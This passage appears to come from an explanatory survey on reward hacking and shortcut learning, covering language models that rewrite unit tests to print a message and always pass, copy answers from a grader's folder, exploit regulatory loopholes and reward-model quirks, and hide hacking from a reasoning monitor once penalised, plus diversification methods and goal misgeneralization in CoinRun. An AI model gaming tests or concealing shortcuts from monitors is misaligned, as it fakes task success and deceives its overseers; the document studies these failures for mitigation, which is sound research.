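A drop in hacking may not last. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Training went through three phases in both models, with each of five seeds:

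1. For about the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most of these failed, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own code could not pass.
2. Until about step 25, rewriting became less common. More attempts tried to solve the problems, but few succeeded.
3. Rewriting then returned in a new form. The new tests printed a message and checked nothing, so they always passed, and this strategy came to dominate.

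Hacking had become less common in the second phase because it earned so little reward, not because anyone had suppressed it. A developer who stopped at step 20 could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because real solutions were too rare to provide much reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and hacking did not return, but it still returned in Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct attempts could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models.

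Their remedy uses the model's internal activity. They wrote 60 pairs of sentences for this purpose, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing anything and one about fixing the underlying problem. The average difference in activity between the two sides gives a direction, and an attempt's shortcut score is how far its activity points that way. A randomly chosen hack had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hack about 97% of the time. In the more effective version of the method, an attempt with an above-average score has its reward r changed to

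r′ = r × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a successful hack one standard deviation above average gets a reward of 0.94 instead of 3.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2, the same hack gets −1.6. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. With α = 2, a real solution with a slightly above-average score would also get a negative reward, so the method depends on how well the score separates hacks from real solutions.

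The table compares this method with two others. One penalizes attempts that a separate language model flags as hacks. The other trains the model with tests it cannot edit. Wu and Tang measured hacking with editable tests and real performance with locked ones, so hacks could not inflate the share of problems solved.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
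|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, no suppression | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty on the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Locked tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Models trained with locked tests solved more problems than models trained without suppression. Penalizing the shortcut score closed 77% of that gap for Phi-4-mini and 65% for Llama-3.2-3B. Locking the tests worked better than the penalty on every measure, and models trained that way rarely hacked even when they could later edit the tests. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method, and they gave the models access to the tests to study hacking.

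Removing opportunities for exploits also helped with larger, already trained models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 such models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. In one task, a model copied the answers from a folder meant for the grader. When Thaman removed the folder, the same model solved the task legitimately. Across the benchmark, similar simple changes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. Some models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which fits Wu and Tang's finding about scarce legitimate reward.

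### New loopholes in patched rules

Many settings have no single loophole to close. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings based on laws, contracts and other rules. In each, a model reads the rules and writes a plan for someone trying to get the best outcome under them. A second model translates the plan into actions and calculates a score. In one setting, a traveler earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plans included buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, which can cost less than a direct ticket.

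After each round of training, the system turned each successful loophole into a rule, or patch, and added it to the next prompt. Any plan that broke a patch received no reward. In 32 settings based on real regulations with the historical fixes removed, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that those fixes had closed. With its weights fixed, the same model found 43% when it saw its own growing list of patches, so the prompts alone did not produce the 61%.

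In a setting based on US drug patents, the model replaced one strategy with another. Brand-name drug companies can delay a cheaper generic version for 30 months by suing its maker, and the first patch allowed only one such delay per generic application. Later patches restricted settlements that delay the generic, and then the use of reformulated drugs to extend protection. Each patch responded to a loophole the model had already used, so the order of the patches roughly matches the order in which its strategies changed.

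Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings. The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Later plans often fit the wording of a patch but kept the mechanism it was meant to stop. Many patches had targeted whatever visibly raised the score and left that mechanism in place.

Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model found its first successful loophole later but still found most of the historical ones.

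This is the clearest case of substitution among these studies, but the reward partly encouraged it. A plan that obeyed the patches earned an extra half point if it beat the best score so far, on top of a reward for its rank in the group, so the model had a continuing incentive to find better strategies. Liu and colleagues measured which loopholes appeared but not whether the plans came to serve the purpose of the rules, so we can't tell from their results how much intended performance recovered.

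### Penalties that have to keep changing

For tasks such as counseling and fiction, no program can check whether an answer is good. Developers often use a reward model instead, which learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It gives each response a score, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

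In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on such scores to reply to counseling patients and write short stories. The scores kept rising, but performance on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. The responses also became repetitive, and by the end about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

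To suppress these patterns, Baldo and colleagues had another language model read 32 recent responses every five training steps. This model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favor and could add one new penalty each time. A judge model then checked every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowered the response's score by half a point. The system dropped a penalty once no response in a training step triggered it.

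In the counseling run, the system found 20 patterns. Rare ones vanished within a few steps of being penalized, while common ones became less frequent but persisted. New patterns kept appearing, so the list tended to grow. A penalty could act only on a pattern that had already appeared, so replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty covered them.

Even so, real performance improved. The table gives benchmark results at their best and averaged over the last quarter of training.

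| Training | Counseling: best | Counseling: late | Stories: best | Stories: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

New proxies kept appearing in this experiment while the intended behavior improved. The penalties seem to have kept any one pattern from spreading too far, so that the useful part of the reward model's score could keep guiding training. The penalties slowed the late benchmark decline but did not eliminate it.

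The same language model proposed the penalties and graded the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the new method. But the ranking was the same when a different model graded it.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 pairs in which the worse response had at least one of the known patterns and the better response had none, then added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. When they trained on the new reward model's scores alone, benchmark performance still rose and then fell. When they ran their method with the new reward model, it found mostly different patterns from the first set.

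The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, at 78.48% and 78.61%. They are a practical example of models that look interchangeable on ordinary test data but reward different things once another model is optimized for high scores.

### Behavior, visible signs and causes

Suppression can act on an unwanted behavior, on a sign that usually accompanies it, or on a cause that makes the behavior available or worthwhile. These can overlap. A repeated phrase, for example, is both a behavior and a sign of an error in the reward model.

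| Suppression | What it acts on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Locked tests (Wu and Tang) | Cause: the opportunity | Very little hacking, best real performance in the study |
| Filtered examples (Khalifa and colleagues) | Cause: learned hacking | Very little hacking, best real performance in the study |
| Penalty on all hacks (Khalifa and colleagues) | Behavior in every form | Real solutions |
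| Patches (Liu and colleagues) | Behavior, one form at a time | New loopholes |
| Changing penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | Signs, one at a time | New patterns, but better responses |
| Retrained reward model (Baldo and colleagues) | Cause, but only the known errors | Mostly new patterns, with a late decline |
| Penalty on the shortcut score (Wu and Tang) | Sign: internal activity | Less hacking, partial recovery |

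Interventions on the cause of an unwanted strategy worked best when they removed the whole opportunity for it or kept the habit from forming. Correcting the cause only partly can still lead to substitution, as it did with the retrained reward model. Penalties on behavior also worked much better when they covered every form of hacking than when they covered only the forms already found.

A sign of unwanted behavior is useful only while it accompanies that behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run that applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

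Wu and Tang also used an indicator of hacking, but they judged success by whether the model rewrote the tests, so the fall in hacking was real. Removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it generated attempts, with the reward unchanged, was less effective, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time.

Changing how models explore strategies during training, without changing what is rewarded, seems to achieve little. Liu and colleagues tested several such changes in three settings. The most effective one, which made the model's attempts less varied, only reduced the share of known loopholes it found from 70% to 57%. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on small grid-based games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of intended performance. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden measure.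 Prompting the models to explore did not fix this, nor did other adjustments. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to the models being competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settle on it before they discover the intended one.

### Differences in capability and measurement

These studies used different models and tasks, so the type of suppression may not explain all the differences in their results. Khalifa and colleagues' model could learn to solve about 78% of its puzzles. In Wu and Tang's study, even the models trained with locked tests solved only 15.2% and 6.8% of the LeetCode problems. A penalty on hacking leaves a model that solves so few problems with much less legitimate reward to learn from. Similarly, in the image experiments, a classifier lost more accuracy in switching to the core feature when that feature was weak.

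Models differ in more than capability. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack the puzzles from the same training examples that taught similar-sized models to do so. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, the intended behavior is to complete laps around a track. One model told to do this scored 22 on the hidden measure, while another from the same family scored 48 without being told. An intervention's success on one model may therefore be weak evidence of how another would respond.

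The measured rate of hacking also depends on what the researchers can detect. In the puzzle task, they could compare every answer with the original puzzle, so even an unfamiliar hack would count. The counseling study counted only patterns that the system had discovered. Late in training, replies contained more than four of these patterns on average without penalties and fewer than two with penalties. But these patterns came from the run with penalties, which trained the model against them, so the comparison could miss habits the system never noticed. The benchmark results are better evidence that the replies improved.

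A hidden measure of intended behavior can also be misleading. One of Çağatan and Zhao's games tests whether a model avoids interfering with its own shutdown, and one model scored nearly perfectly. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked onto it.

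## Searching on purpose for models that use other strategies

Retraining a network with new seeds may never produce a model with the intended strategy if every run shares an inductive bias toward the same proxy. Some researchers therefore train several models together and reward them for differing, while requiring each one to fit the labeled data. They then use extra information to choose among the models. This works only if at least one model uses the intended strategy, so these methods also test whether training can reach that strategy.

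### Making predictions independent

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. It needs labeled training examples and also unlabeled examples of the inputs the model will face later. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labeled data. R(fᵢ) is a penalty for using labels in the wrong proportions on the unlabeled data, which discourages a head from giving every unlabeled example the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data:

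MI = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

When both heads are certain of their answers, p(a, b) is the share of unlabeled examples that the first head labels a and the second labels b. Similarly, p(a) is the share that the first head labels a, and p(b) is the share that the second labels b. The sum is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.

Lee and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Suppose the unlabeled photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass, with all four combinations equally common. Four rules based on the animal and the background fit the training data. If one head has learned to use the background, the other head could learn any of the four.

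| Rule for the second head | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Mutual information with the background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | camel | cow | 0.69 |
| Follow the animal | cow | camel | 0 |
| "Camel" only if both features point to it | cow | cow | 0.22 |
| "Camel" if either feature points to it | camel | camel | 0.22 |

Only the animal rule reduces the mutual information to zero. Lee and colleagues choose between the heads by labeling the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeping the head that gets the most right. In this example, one labeled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between them.

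With more features, the objective no longer singles out the intended rule. In the earlier example, shape and four other features always agree in training. Suppose the unlabeled data contain all 32 patterns equally often. The predictions of any two rules that copy different features then have zero mutual information. Only four of the ten such pairs include shape, so two heads could satisfy the objective perfectly with one copying color and the other copying size.

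### What DivDis found

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on telling waterbirds from landbirds, after removing every training photograph with a misleading background. The unlabeled photographs still included some. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. GroupDRO and JTT, the reweighting methods described earlier, reached 47.1% and 26.5%. These methods give extra weight to exceptions, and the training data had none. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels.

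The diversity was essential, because worst-group accuracy was only 36.0% when Lee and colleagues trained two separate networks in the ordinary way and used the same procedure to choose between them. DivDis with four extra labels also did better than two methods that trained directly on 128 extra labels.

The method also worked on a text task, where the model had to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, negation words such as "never" were a perfect shortcut for recognizing contradictions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.8% with ordinary training to 71.5% with the method.

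DivDis was less impressive when the training data already contained some exceptions to the shortcut. On photographs of faces, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning its settings. JTT reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

DivDis's gain on a natural shortcut was also small. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors inserted as treatment, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised a standard score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. Lee and colleagues also chose the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the shortcut in advance.

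### Independence or disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward disagreement instead of independence. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model to fit the labeled data while paying a penalty on each unlabeled example:

−log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

Here p₁(0) is the probability the first model gives to label 0, and so on. If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead gives label 1 a probability of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

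The two papers criticize each other's measure. Lee and colleagues point out that a model can disagree with another on every unlabeled input by reversing the other's answers, while still using the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues tested both measures on a two-feature task much like one in the DivDis paper and found that minimizing mutual information selected the wrong rule.

The disagreement comes from the unlabeled data. Lee and colleagues' task had unlabeled points for all four combinations of the two features, but Pagliardini and colleagues' version had them only for the two combinations missing from training. In the animal example, the unlabeled images would show only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal head would then contradict the background head every time, which D-BAT rewards. But each head's answer would also determine the other's, so their mutual information would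 be 0.69, as high as for two identical heads.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how the results of D-BAT and DivDis depend on the share of unlabeled inputs for which the shortcut gives the right answer. In a two-feature task, they proved that D-BAT's second model learns the intended rule when this share is zero. When it is one half, the second model learns the shortcut in reverse, even though that contradicts the training labels. A version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other learns the intended rule at one half, but at zero it learns an equal mix of both features.

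Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in images that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Each method did best at a different share, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other shares. They always reported the best model in the set, so accuracy fell because the methods failed to find the intended strategy, not because the wrong model was chosen. In practice, designers can't calculate the share without labels, so they may not know which method suits their data.

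The unlabeled inputs can also be too unlike the intended task. Pagliardini and colleagues got 73.3% accuracy on the cars and trucks when D-BAT's unlabeled images came from the test distribution, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 58.0% when they replaced the vehicles in the unlabeled images with other things, such as frogs and cats. On a similar task with coats and dresses, the same kind of change lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.0%.

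They also warn that a poor choice of unlabeled data can create a new shortcut. If the unlabeled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second model can learn to tell them apart, then keep using the original shortcut on the training images and give the opposite answer on the unlabeled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that larger networks can do this more easily, which may be why they needed a much weaker penalty.

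Training more models did not solve these problems, as Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two. They also found that accuracy depended heavily on the choice of architecture and pretraining, with the second-best choice lowering it by up to 20 points. With the training data fixed, they could pick unlabeled data that led a simple network to the intended rule and left a ResNet-18 guessing at random, or the reverse. The objective requires only that the models differ, and the network's inductive bias still influences which different model training finds.

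### Using different parts of the input

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, avoid the need for unlabeled data during training. They compare models by their input gradients, which show how each model's output would respond to small changes in the input. For every pair of models and every training example, they add a penalty of

∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

where g₁ and g₂ are the two models' scores for their top labels and h is the input, or a pretrained network's representation of it. For a linear model, the gradient is just the list of weights. A model that uses only color has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only shape has (0, 1). Their product is 0, whereas two models that both use color have a product of 1.

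Teney and colleagues tested this on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each tile predicted the label perfectly in training. They then randomized three tiles at a time to see whether any model could use the fourth. The table shows the accuracy of the best model for each tile, where chance is 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
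|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Trained with only that tile predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

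One ordinary model would be enough if the designers wanted the digit, but even 32 would include none that used the vehicle. With the gradient penalty, a set of eight models included one that used the vehicle slightly, and even 96 models did not reach the accuracy that the vehicle tile allowed. Lee and colleagues tested four DivDis heads on the same task, and these barely learned to use the vehicle. Four heads still did better than two, perhaps because the task had four features, whereas extra models did not help in Benoit and colleagues' experiments.

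The gradient penalty needs many models because two models can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same tile. Each tile was 8 by 8 pixels, so 64 models could each use a different pixel of the digit and incur no penalty. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad used a similar penalty in *Predicting is not Understanding* and found that many of their models relied on one or a few isolated pixels.

They added a second penalty that discourages a model from responding to changes that would not occur in natural images. To learn which changes are natural, they trained a separate network to compress and reconstruct unlabeled images, including images with every combination of tiles. Four models were then enough to cover all four tiles. When they trained eight models and then fine-tuned each one on the parts of the image it already used most, accuracy was 99.7% on the digit, 90.9% on the house number,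 81.4% on the clothing and 67.4% on the vehicle, close to the maximum for each.

This is the strongest result on this task, but it depends on the designers choosing the directions in which models should differ. The method used unlabeled images to identify which parts varied together and which varied separately. If two tiles had always changed together in those images too, the method would have had no basis for treating them as separate features.

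All the accuracies in the table also assume perfect selection, since each comes from the model that did best on that test set. In a cancer-detection task with images from different hospitals, the later method's best model reached 82.5% on a new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. But the best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for another. A small labeled sample from the new hospital would probably be enough to choose a model, because accuracy on 1% of its images correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

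A designer can sometimes choose between models without any new labels. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to show which image regions influenced two DivDis heads. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could pick the right head from the heat maps for a single training image.

### Two candidate rewards

The same approach can apply to an agent's goals. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested it on the video game from the earlier discussion of goals, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level in training. They moved the coin to random places and used a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which works as follows:

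1. The agent trains on the original levels and records which situations earned a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels without receiving any reward information.
3. ACE uses both sets of observations to produce two candidate reward functions. Here, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
4. A person sees one picture for each candidate and picks the correct one, which provides one bit of information.
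5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen reward function instead of the game's own reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested four agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the candidate | 71.7% |

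The first row shows why the ordinary agent's 59.1% is not good evidence that it sought the coin. An agent can pick up many coins by accident on its way to the right. The ordinary agent sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall with a coin visible behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation.

The candidates therefore included the intended goal, and one human choice was enough to select it. But this was a single game with one obvious proxy, and the new levels already separated that proxy from the coin. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare ACE with an agent that received the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from a wrong goal rather than poor play. Because ACE is proprietary, they also do not explain how it generates candidates, the step most likely to fail when a task has many proxies.

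The reward models used to train language models are a harder case. In the counseling experiment described earlier, a language model's replies developed about 20 patterns that seemed to exploit the reward model. A person could choose between two candidate reward models only if they differed in which such patterns they rewarded, and a candidate that didn't reward some of the patterns might still reward others.

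### Editing a model within its Rashomon set

If researchers can describe the near-optimal set mathematically, they can search it directly. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, called prototypes. Such a network might classify a bird as an auklet because its head resembles the head in a prototype. People can look at the prototypes and spot any that rely on something irrelevant.

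The full Rashomon set of such a network is too complicated to compute. Donnelly and colleagues therefore fix the prototypes and all the earlier layers, and vary only the final weights, which determine how much each prototype counts. Near the best weights w*, the set is approximately

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L(w*)

where θ is the highest loss allowed and the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. As in linear regression, this is an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means finding a point in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero.

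In the earlier regression example with two highly correlated features, a model could drop either feature and stay near-optimal by shifting that feature's weight to the other. Dropping both would raise the loss by 0.995, about a hundred times the tolerance. Similar compensation happened in one of the image models, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight on another.

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares to the training images of 100 bird species, with a different color for each species. They trained a network on these images and asked 31 people recruited online to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. Each participant removed about 81 prototypes on average. Validation accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, and the computation took 2.1 minutes per person, compared with 93.7 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network.

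In a skin-cancer model, the researchers found that ten of the 21 prototypes either focused outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They could remove nine of these, which raised test accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to the method, removing the tenth, which also seemed to be a shortcut, would take the model outside the Rashomon set. When they removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

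That warning applies only to models with the same prototypes and earlier layers. A network with different prototypes might classify skin cancer accurately without the suspect feature. Users can expand the set by adding prototypes from other parts of the training images, but this helps only if the earlier layers already represent the intended feature.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Instead of picking a model from a fixed set, designers can use disagreement within the set to decide which inputs to label next. *REALITrees* presents a method that does this with the complete Rashomon set of small decision trees. Each tree h votes on the label of every unlabeled input, and its vote has the weight

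w_h = exp(−β L(h)) / Σ exp(−β L(h′))

where L is the tree's loss, including a penalty for each leaf, and the sum covers every tree in the set. A larger β gives more influence to the trees with the lowest loss. The method asks for the label of the input on which the weighted vote is most evenly split, then recomputes the whole set with the new label included.

Suppose three trees have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first tree disagrees with the other two about one input, the vote splits 50–50. If only the third tree disagrees about another input, the vote splits 80–20. The method would therefore query the first input, and either answer would count against trees with half of the total weight.

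Many near-optimal trees encode the same function, so a vote among trees can count that function many times. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that tries to prevent these related trees from exaggerating agreement. REALITrees deliberately keeps them, on the grounds that a function supported by many near-optimal trees has more evidence. That argument is questionable, because the number of trees that encode a function also depends on how many ways it can be written as a tree.

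*REALITrees* reports that its method learned faster than committees of randomly varied trees, particularly when the labels were moderately noisy. The method also avoids one weakness of DivDis and D-BAT because it lists every near-optimal tree and so cannot miss one. But the tolerance can still exclude the intended tree. The experiments started with 20 labeled examples and raised the tolerance only until at least two trees qualified.

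The method also needs unlabeled inputs on which the strategies disagree. In the five-feature example, if every unlabeled input were 00000 or 11111, all of the billion fitting rules would agree on them, so labeling these inputs could not rule out any of the rules.

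## How much information it takes to specify the intended behavior

A label helps to choose between two strategies only if they give different outputs for that input. Even when the training data include thousands of such inputs, the labels may not be enough to determine which strategy the designers want. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* for data that combine several sources, such as scans from different hospitals. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relationship to the label stays the same when other conditions change. A spurious feature may match the label more often in one source than in another.

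### Two causal explanations of the same data

Their example has two features, which we can call shape and color, and two sources that each supply half the data. In one possible world shape causes the label, and in the other color does. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| Cause of the label | Shape, source 1 | Shape, source 2 | Color, source 1 | Color, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
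| Shape | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Color | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In the combined data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85% of the time in both worlds. Whichever feature is the cause, we would expect both features to match in 6,375 of 10,000 examples, only color in 2,125, only shape in 1,125 and neither in 375. Collecting more of the same data can't distinguish the two worlds, because they produce the same distribution.

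The most accurate classifier for these data copies color. Suppose that after deployment, whichever feature is spurious matches the label only 10% of the time. The classifier stays 85% accurate if color is the cause, but its accuracy falls to 10% if shape is the cause.

Lin and colleagues tested several methods on colored images of handwritten digits, with one dataset for each world. The table shows accuracy after the spurious feature changed in this way.

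| Method | Knows the source of each image | Shape is the cause | Color is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Guessing the sources | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The method that infers the sources starts from an ordinary classifier and assumes that this classifier relies on the spurious feature, which is true when shape is the cause but not when color is. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that support the same best classifier in every source. It worked in both cases because it was given the sources.

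Lin and colleagues prove that, for any data from a process of this kind, some other process would produce the same data but has different invariant features. A method that uses only inputs and labels can therefore succeed only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

The source of each example resolves the ambiguity here because only the spurious feature's reliability changes between sources. If H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits, then in the world where shape is the cause

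H(label | shape, source) = H(label | shape) = 0.811

H(label | color, source) = 0.595 < H(label | color) = 0.610

Lin and colleagues show that their method needs extra information that meets two conditions. It must not improve predictions that already use the invariant features, and it must expose some change in every spurious feature.

Annotations can provide this information in place of a list of sources. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiling in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. They withheld gender from their method but gave it other, loosely related annotations, such as whether the person wore eyeglasses. With one annotation, accuracy under the least favorable test conditions was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization did better, reaching 75.0%, with a single directly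 relevant annotation, the person's gender.

### Counting the labels

New labels also provide information, and the number needed depends on which rules the designers are willing to consider. In the earlier example with five features that always agree in training, suppose the designers know that the right rule copies one feature, but not which one. They can identify it from the labels of three inputs, 10011, 01010 and 00101, where the digits stand for shape, color, size, texture and background. Each feature has a different sequence of values across these inputs, such as 1, 0, 0 for shape and 0, 1, 0 for color, so the three labels match only one feature. Two labels aren't always enough, because they have only four possible outcomes and there are five candidates.

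If any Boolean rule is possible, the label of one pattern gives no information about the labels of the others. Each new label halves the number of rules that fit, so two rules still fit after 29 labels. The designers therefore need labels for all 30 unseen patterns.

Designers who already know the rule may need fewer labels to convey it. The table gives both numbers for each class of rules.

| Class of rules | Rules that fit | Labels to discover an unknown rule, at worst | Labels to convey "copy shape" |
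|---|---|---|---|
| Any Boolean rule | 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 30 |
| Monotone rules | 7,579 | 20 | 2 |
| "All of these features are 1" | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Copies of one feature | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Monotone rules never switch from 1 to 0 when a feature rises from 0 to 1. If 10000 has the label 1, so must every other pattern in which shape is 1. If 01111 has the label 0, so must every other pattern in which shape is 0. These two labels settle all 30 patterns and eliminate 7,578 rules. The number of labels needed depends on how many other patterns each one settles, which the number of candidate rules alone doesn't determine.

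The savings grow quickly with the number of features. With 20 features that always agree in training, an unrestricted learner would need 1,048,574 more labels, while a learner that considers only rules that copy a single feature would need five. But a restriction helps only if the learner can still represent the intended rule. If the right answer sometimes changes from 1 to 0 as a feature increases, a monotone learner can't learn the rule from any number of labels.

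Neural networks can represent a huge range of rules, but they don't need labels for every possible input, because their inductive bias favors some rules over others. Nobody can write that bias down as a list of candidate rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much extra data it takes to change which rule a network learns.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, and it learned to go right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

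Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how often the agent went for the coin in new levels, and doing so in more levels helped further. This effect is surprisingly strong given how little reward an agent would lose by ignoring the coin. An agent that only moved right would still get the coin in the other 98% of levels, and in a similar test by Armstrong and colleagues, such an agent got a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time by accident. At that rate, it would lose only about 0.9% of the available reward. With a tolerance of 1%, it would still be in the Rashomon set, so the altered levels seem to have changed which near-optimal agent training found.

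Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, so 2% is 2,000 levels, far more than the minimum in the table. One level with a misplaced coin is logically enough to distinguish "go right" from "get the coin", but a network could memorize a single exception, as the classifier studied by Puli and colleagues did, and keep using the proxy everywhere else.

The altered examples don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a CoinRun level also went for coins elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze game in which the agent looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite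 large, possibly because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese. In CoinRun, running to the end of the level could take the agent past the coin.

Designers may also misjudge which proxy they need to rule out. The CoinRun system had an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future reward, and the two learned different proxies from the same experience. The critic's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall.

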